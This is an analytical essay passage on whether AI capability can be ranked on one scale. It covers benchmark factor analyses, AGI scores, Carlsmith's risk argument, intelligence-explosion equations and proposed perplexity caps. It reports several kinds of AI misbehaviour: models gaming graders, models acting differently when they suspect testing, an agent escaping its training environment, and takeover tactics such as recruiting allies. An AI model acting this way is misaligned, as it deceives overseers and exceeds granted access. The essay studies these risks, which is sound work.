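In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). They concluded that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic". The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so further analysis could still find a general factor behind them, as it did with Thurstone's separate abilities. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling,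 which is hard to explain if there is only one ability to improve. The sample was small, and the statistical model fitted it rather poorly.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample and found a strong general factor. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 when people take typical mental tests.

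Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result in late 2025. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component, to which all the benchmarks contributed, and a much smaller one that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the smaller component tended to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

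Two other studies also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Most models had scores for only some of the benchmarks, so his main result comes from a smaller group with complete scores.

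| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | All with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards, out of 39 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Most of these percentages are above the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give as typical for people. They are not strictly comparable, though, because the methods differ and a shorter list of similar tests tends to give a higher figure.

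Krakauer also thinks the general factor is weakening. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that the fall may be due to chance, since the later group is so small.

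His other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. When he removed the general factor from the scores on five tests, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But all five tests contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores, which forces that model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. With five tests of similar spread, the average correlation then has to be about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. For example, scores on hard mathematics and hard science still tended to rise together, but neither did so with scores on routine arithmetic and coding.

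### Why models that are good at one thing are good at others

A strong general factor among AI models can arise without any general ability. Suppose two companies each release a model in 2023 and another in 2025, and test all four on coding and drawing.

| Model | Coding | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| First company, 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| Second company, 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| First company, 2025 | 80 | 70 |
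| Second company, 2025 | 70 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at drawing. But coding and drawing scores correlate at 0.92 across all four models, because each company's later model is better at everything than its earlier one.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, but warns that this figure depends heavily on how far apart the models' release dates are. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, his general factor still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor also correlated with model size, at 0.54, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

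Shared training is another likely cause. Developers train language models on overlapping text from the internet, so a model that has learned more of it will tend to know more about both law and medicine. The choice of tests also inflates the factor. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured spatial ability, and their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were close to being one test given three times. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its own 75% partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which appear to measure the same thing.

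Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations that would produce almost the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do everything. The component that distinguishes Claude is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are also evidence for it.

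This repeats the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, except that companies rather than nature made the minds being compared. A general factor describes how models differ from one another. As with people, it does not show that any of them contains a single faculty. It also misses any weakness that all models share equally, such as an inability to form lasting memories, however much that weakness limits them.

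For language models of the past few years, the results weaken the fifth step of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. These models' abilities correlate strongly enough that most reasonable composite scores will rank a much newer model above an older one. The evidence doesn't show how to rank a language model against an octopus or a person.

### Close contests

Epoch AI also turns benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they first fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, and predicts each score from the gap between them:

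score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. Because the method places every benchmark on the same scale, it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

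Ho and colleagues write that the formula assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They chose it because it was the simplest option and they wanted to see whether it would work. It predicts scores fairly well on most benchmarks with plenty of data. Its errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a software engineering test and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

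Such differences can decide which of two leading models ranks first. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Asking which model is more capable is then much like asking whether a mathematician is more intelligent than a persuasive speaker.

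Models rank in yet another order on work outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In the October 2026 results, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November their successors were roughly level on the index, but on the real work Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. Hong (2026) adds in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

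Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers often want to separate new models from old ones rather than compare models with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train a model for the test, as a school might coach its pupils for the SAT. These problems would affect any index made from benchmarks, however good its statistics.

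A broad set of realistic tasks does not produce an agreed order either. Analysts at SemiAnalysis built an index from 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on this index, although it describes the model as bad at software engineering. On Epoch AI's tasks, Fable 5.2 scores well above GPT-6.2 Astra. Both groups had sensible reasons for choosing their tasks, so this looks like a real case of the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

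Comparisons with people are even more uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, but calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks.

### An AGI score from psychometrics

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how far AI is from human-level intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the version of the hierarchy under g that most modern IQ tests follow.

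They chose the theory because they consider it the best-tested account of human abilities, and humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also wanted a list of specified tasks because people kept redefining AGI whenever a machine mastered something new, and a fixed list would make that harder.

The definition has ten domains, each worth 10%. A system earns marks by passing tests adapted from ones psychologists give to people, and AGI requires full marks.

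| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and better in seven, so it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. Its score of 57%, however, depends heavily on how the domains are divided and weighted. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory, where GPT-5 is weak. Combining those three into one domain and weighting the resulting eight equally would raise its score to 65%, with no change in what it can do.

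Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading", because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and questions the use of a simple average, since one severe deficit can impair everything else a mind does. It raises each domain score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Lower values of p make weak domains count more heavily. With p at 1, this is the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. With p at ½, the score is 49%. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero for any system that scores zero in even one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues make this criticism harder to resist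 by comparing a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, because if minds work that way, adding up the parts is the wrong way to score them.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the psychological theory from the choices that its users made. Psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, but its users had to adapt the tests to machines, set the weights and decide what counts as a pass, and the paper argues that they should disclose those decisions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about human standards also applies, because each domain is worth at most ten points and GPT-5 could not raise its score by becoming better at mathematics than any person. This cap is reasonable for deciding whether a machine has reached human level, but it makes the score a poor measure of how capable the machine is.

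The word "general" also causes confusion. In psychometrics, general intelligence refers to the correlations between abilities, and people at every level of ability show it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word to mean breadth combined with competence. Ilić and Gignac explain that, in the psychometric sense, AGI could be present in weak and strong models alike, because it is a pattern across models.

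Critics looking for IQ research in AI can find it in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues. The theory they use descends from Spearman's work, and one of the three psychologists it is named after, Raymond Cattell, advocated eugenics. Their paper also cites Jensen for the comparison of overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower. But their score does not depend on any claim about genes or groups, and their main finding is that current AI's abilities are too uneven for the total score to be trusted alone.

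### What one number is good for

A single number works best for following progress over several years. New generations of models are usually better at almost everything, so the choice of weights matters little. Individual benchmarks are poor for this purpose because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score closely tracks another measure of progress, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data.

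The size of a gap between two scores means less than which score is higher. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index with IQ because the size of an interval on either scale depends on modelling assumptions. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which is linear growth. By their conversion, the same progress multiplies the length of the tasks models can complete by about 7.6 a year, which is exponential growth. Kelly complained in his essay on The Technium that nobody could show him exponential growth in machine intelligence. Whether the growth is exponential depends on which of these quantities is plotted, and the same is true of any curve that forecasts an "intelligence explosion".

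A profile of separate scores is more useful than a total for comparing an AI with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing systems and a sample of people on ten mental faculties and reporting where the system falls relative to the people on each. A system above the human median on all ten would be at least as good as a typical person in every area, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would be far better. Both statements compare the system with people one faculty at a time, so neither requires deciding how much each faculty counts, though somebody still has to choose the ten.

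An overall score is least useful for judging whether a system can do one particular thing. Epoch AI cautions that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its field.

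## Does the case for AI risk need a single scale?

Defenders of the case for AI risk can answer the charge about IQ by dropping the word "intelligence". They can instead list the abilities that would make a misaligned system dangerous and ask whether companies are likely to build a system that has them. This capability-based formulation uses no overall measure of intelligence. If it works, the argument does not depend on any ranking of minds.

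### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set the argument out in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world to whoever does them very well. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military or political strategy.
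- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is accurate enough to show what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

Carlsmith then gives six premises about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. Companies will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost (65%).
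2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40%).
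6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Most of the premises concern incentives, engineering, damage and value, so they don't compare minds. The first premise does compare the system with people, but one task at a time. A system could qualify through research and strategy alone, even if it were bad at poetry. Someone still has to decide which tasks bring power, but that is a factual question, and it doesn't require measuring persuasion and engineering on a common scale.

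The fifth premise also involves a comparison between the AI systems seeking power and the people trying to stop them. One side can win this contest even if the two can't be measured on a common scale. The result also depends on numbers, money, weapons and who moves first.

Carlsmith does use the language of a single scale in his introduction, where he describes creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves as playing with fire. A critic can fairly cite this as another AI risk writer ranking minds, but none of his six premises relies on that language.

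### Gorillas and centre fielders

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, answered Kelly's objection that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Human Compatible* (2019) and an essay adapted from it, Russell agreed that IQ is a crude measure of people and that it didn't apply to the AI systems of the time, since Google's search engine couldn't play chess and Deep Blue couldn't answer search queries. But if "smarter than a human" is meaningless, he wrote, then so is "smarter than a gorilla", which would imply that gorillas have nothing to fear from humans.

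The example shows that rejecting the scale doesn't make anyone safe, but not which human abilities gave us power over gorillas or that a machine would have them. Russell also supported his argument by saying that AI systems' abilities in different areas were uncorrelated, but the later factor analyses of language models found strong correlations. If anything, these correlations help his case, because a new model that is better at one thing is usually better at many others.

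*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts all five of his main claims but points out that superintelligence could still exist. It gives the example of centre fielders in baseball, who have to run, throw, judge pitches and hit with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the essay's author at each of these skills.

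One reader objected in the comments that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but understand the components of intelligence much less well. This is a good objection to anyone who says that a machine beats people at intelligence as a whole, but it is weaker against Carlsmith, who lists tasks instead of components of a mind.

CITP also expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. If so, there may be no single moment when AI becomes "smarter than us". A system could become dangerous long before it surpassed people in every dimension, if the few things it did better were the ones that bring power.

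### What training rewards

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a recent version of the argument in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for the next year alone. His estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but he defines a takeover by who prevails, without mentioning how intelligent the systems are.

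His explanation of why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals doesn't mention it either. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Suppose a model's honest attempts succeed on 20% of a set of hard problems, while convincing fakes get past the grader 30% of the time. Training will then make the model more likely to fake, although nobody intended that. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his further point that systems can recognise when they are being tested and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want, which makes good test results less reassuring than they look.

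Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that, on the current path, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. But his test is whether a system could overthrow the government, so he could make the same forecast without the word "superintelligence".

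### Thresholds for separate capabilities

AI companies already set many of their safety rules separately for each kind of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds, each with its own "High" threshold above which the company promises extra safeguards.

| Capability | What counts as "High" |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helping someone with only basic training to make a known biological or chemical threat |
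| Cybersecurity | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities |
| AI self-improvement | Helping as much as a strong mid-career engineer would if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant |

OpenAI's framework rates three categories of risk separately and doesn't combine them into a total. In July 2025 OpenAI applied the High safeguards for biology to its ChatGPT agent without deciding that the system was High in the other two categories. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also has separate levels for different risks, including harmful manipulation.

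In 2026 much of the attention went to AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of their reasoning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the systems' actions, and how the company uses its computing power. Someone who thought general intelligence was a myth could still measure all of these.

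A serious weakness of separate thresholds is that they cover only the dangers somebody thought to list. A teacher who knows that a pupil is good at every other subject can expect good marks in a new one. Similarly, people could use a reliable overall measure to anticipate an ability that nobody has tested. Those who give up the scale have to produce evidence for each dangerous ability, which protects them from the charge about IQ but leaves them with less to say about abilities nobody has foreseen.

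### A quantity that feeds back

One part of the traditional case does seem to need a scale. This is the intelligence explosion, Good's name for what would follow if each machine designed a better one. For this to happen, some quantity has to grow, and its growth has to speed up further growth. A simple equation for it is:

dA/dt = c × A^p

Here A is the machine's ability, t is time in years, c sets the overall speed, and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. The results below assume that A starts at 1 and c is 0.5.

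| p | Years until A reaches 2 | Years until 4 | Years until 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which is the explosion. With p at 2, A would become infinite after two years, so in practice something would have to stop the growth before then.

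If A stands for general intelligence, the equation has no definite meaning, because nobody has a unit for intelligence, and the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on what is plotted. An explosion of general intelligence would have to be measured on a scale with a true zero, where "twice as much" meant something. IQ is not such a scale, so this version of the argument assumes more about the scale than the mental testers ever did.

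AI research ability is easier to measure. A company can estimate how many times faster its research goes with AI than without it. OpenAI does roughly this in its framework. One sign that AI has reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Describing an explosion in research ability doesn't require ranking a chimpanzee or deciding how much persuasion counts.

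But the conclusion also becomes narrower. The feedback loop would produce systems that are extremely good at AI research, but showing that they would be good at politics or biology takes a further argument. The usual answer is that these systems could train models for those fields too. That is plausible for skills a model can practise on a computer, but less so for skills where it has to wait weeks for an experiment or years for an election. According to Patel, Christiano thinks these delays may give people little protection, because a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left humans with very little chance of controlling it.

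Recent data don't show conclusively whether an explosion has begun. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, including one that becomes infinite on a finite date. Three of the measures had sped up, apparently because of models trained to reason at length. The fourth, on which models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, had not. Two straight lines fit best overall, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. The three measures that sped up focused heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

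### "Betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson made fun of the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2011 blog post called *The Betterness Explosion*. He asked readers to imagine a person who discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve himself and then the theory, and can soon improve everything from his jokes to his business. The story is silly because there is no such thing as betterness in general. People make things better through many small discoveries, most of which are useful in only one area. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is much the same, a name for being better at mental tasks. If he is right, no single insight will raise every ability at once, and one small team is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

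I. J. Good would have found this hard to answer in 1965, but the success of language models has since given his side some evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI methods mostly harness abilities that come from one simple process, training a program to predict a huge body of text. That process improved translation, programming and legal reasoning together, without anyone having to find a separate theory of each. Hanson's essay gives no reason to expect these abilities to improve together.

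His picture still fits much of what happens after the prediction stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic runs thousands of separate environments for this purpose, which amounts to many specific improvements. A defender of the explosion can also narrow the claim to AI research, which is only one field, though improving it may itself take many small discoveries.

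### Thorstad's doubts about growth

David Thorstad also argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a quantity to measure, but doubts that its growth would keep accelerating. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks hold back the whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop it. Large increases in computing power have also tended to bring only modest gains in performance.

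Thorstad uses research on computer chips to show that ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, keeping chips improving at the usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But the number of components on a chip doubled more than twenty times over that period, so each doubling took, on average, about 15% more research than the one before. In the equation, p falls below 1 only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. So if chips had done the research themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, chip progress would have accelerated. Research gets harder in Thorstad's example, but not fast enough to prevent an explosion. AI software may behave differently from chips, and there is much less history to judge it by.

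The bottleneck objection is stronger. Suppose a fifth of the time in AI research goes on experiments that AI can't speed up. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the whole process goes only 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times faster. Researchers might learn to get more out of each experiment, which would loosen the limit. Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 offer a little evidence for this. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, because better algorithms had improved capability more than larger training runs had. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments use so much of it.

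Thorstad's point about modest gains has the same problem with units as the argument he is attacking. In chess, each doubling of a program's computing power adds a fairly steady number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. The rating scale is logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of wins to losses by ten. A program that gained 400 points a year would beat its version from two years earlier about a hundred times for every loss. Its growth would look steady on a plot of ratings but explosive on a plot of win-loss ratios.

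If Thorstad is right, the case for AI risk loses some of its urgency, but Carlsmith's argument survives. His premises require only that ability grow far enough by 2070, not that it grow explosively. Explosive growth matters because it would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes, and could let one company get far ahead of everyone else.

### From more capable to in charge

A system that is better than people at many important tasks might still be unable to take power from them. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player, because skill is only part of what decides a game. Humanity would start with the police, the power stations and eight billion people. Carlsmith allows for this in his fifth premise, where he gives the systems only a 40% chance of disempowering humanity even after they have done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

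The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a larger argument on this gap in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the familiar line from the mouse to Einstein measures the wrong thing, because control depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans owe their power more to technology than to biology. AI tools also make people more capable, so it is a mistake to compare a future machine with a person who has none. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever do much better than teams of trained people using simple software at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They conclude that governments and companies should worry less about how capable AI becomes and more about keeping capability from turning into power. The methods are mostly familiar, such as giving a system only the access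 it needs, monitoring it, and building in ways to shut it off.

Much of this is compatible with the case for AI risk. Carlsmith picks out dangerous tasks by the power they bring, so he can agree that power is what matters. The disagreement is over how well people can keep capability and power separate. Capability can be a way of getting power. In the lecture that Gibbs describes, Christiano said that a system working against a government could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and leave the public unsure whether AI or the government was to blame. People may also give a system more access because that makes it more useful, which is why Carlsmith's second premise is about incentives.

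One recent incident supports both sides. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped the sealed environment where it was being trained. The agent got access that nobody had given it, which Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards are supposed to prevent, but the company noticed and was able to stop. Settling the dispute would take evidence about how such safeguards hold up against systems that are very good at hacking and persuasion. A general ranking of minds would add little to that evidence.

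### The argument over "model IQ"

A single scale has nevertheless reappeared in proposals for slowing AI down. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which Constantin quotes them as calling their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

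Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, on average, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A better model might have a perplexity of 3. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is also lower when prediction is better. They usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning.

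Pachocki had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier, when he published OpenAI's figures. According to 机器之心's summary, he argued that this one number covers a wide range of abilities, does not hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and can be measured before the riskier stage of training begins. His last reason was that it might give warning of abilities nobody has tested for; separate thresholds do not provide that warning.

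Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. He praised loss as a research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit, the first being that it does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

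| Model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but ranks only third on the index. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

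The second drawback he gives is that companies could easily game the measure. A developer could change the end of pretraining so that the loss looked worse without weakening the finished product. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

Third, a cap on pretraining might push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's misalignment scores for four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. The score improved from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that a stronger pretrained model is easier to align. Kaplan rightly called this preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved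 better only during tests.

Others had raised similar problems. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost level on OpenAI's graph, despite nearly three years of obvious progress between them. Scores also depend on the text and method each company uses, so they are hard to compare between companies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines how much a cap would achieve. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did at the leading edge. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

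Perplexity also can't measure how far a machine is ahead of people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, a 2022 paper by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, found that volunteers guessing the next word of internet text did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure AI overtook people several years ago, while it was still making elementary mistakes in arithmetic. OpenAI's leaders do not rely on perplexity for everything, since they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

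Critics of the field will find the phrase "model IQ" revealing, and it does show how easily people in the industry reach for IQ when they want one number for a mind. But the number itself, perplexity, comes from information theory, the mathematics of compressing and sending messages. It has no roots in mental testing and involves no comparison between people. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the practical problem when OpenAI published its graph. In a remark that thezvi quotes, he wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict a precise quantity, but nobody can yet say in advance how that quantity relates to danger.

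Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds three measures. According to 机器之心, he wants companies to track an overall capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Of the three, only the overall score ranks models on a single scale. The other two bear directly on whether people could keep control of AI.

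## Criticism of intelligence as a value-laden concept

Some critics think the deeper problem with "intelligence" is that someone has to decide which abilities count. A company that tracks hacking and AI research separately no longer ranks minds, but someone still chose those two abilities. This objection does not depend on g, heredity or eugenics, or on whether anyone in AI knows of Spearman's work.

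### Thick concepts

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Calling a man cruel, for example, describes how he treats others and condemns it. Cave argues that "intelligent" is also thick. A manager who calls a colleague intelligent reports that she reasons well and praises her for it. People rarely use the word for someone who can calm a frightened child, though that also takes skill in reading a situation.

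Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, conclude that nobody can define intelligence without a value judgement. A definition has to include some abilities and leave out others, and no observation shows where the boundary lies. Defining intelligence as g, as some psychologists do in the hope of avoiding the problem, still requires somebody to choose the tests, even though a statistician can calculate g without judging what matters. Psychologists defend the tests by showing that scores predict school results, careers and health, outcomes they picked because people care about them.

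Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li do not think this makes research on intelligence worthless. Health is also a thick concept, and doctors still cure people. What matters for AI risk is whether a writer can describe a system as intelligent without also praising it. Philosophers disagree about whether description can be separated from evaluation in thick concepts generally, but the separation looks easier for "can plan a cyberattack" than for "intelligent".

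### The choices behind definitions of AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by the choices their authors made. These are the main ones:

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | Doing paid work | Doing whatever people value |
| Do physical tasks count? | No | Yes, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
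| Does it matter how the system works? | No, only what it achieves | Yes, it should think or learn as people do |
| Must it be good at many different things? | Yes | No, if it matches what human intelligence achieves |
| Whose intelligence is the standard? | One person's | A group's, perhaps all of humanity's |
| Does intelligence include choosing good goals? | No, only reaching them | Yes |
| Must the definition be measurable? | Yes | No |

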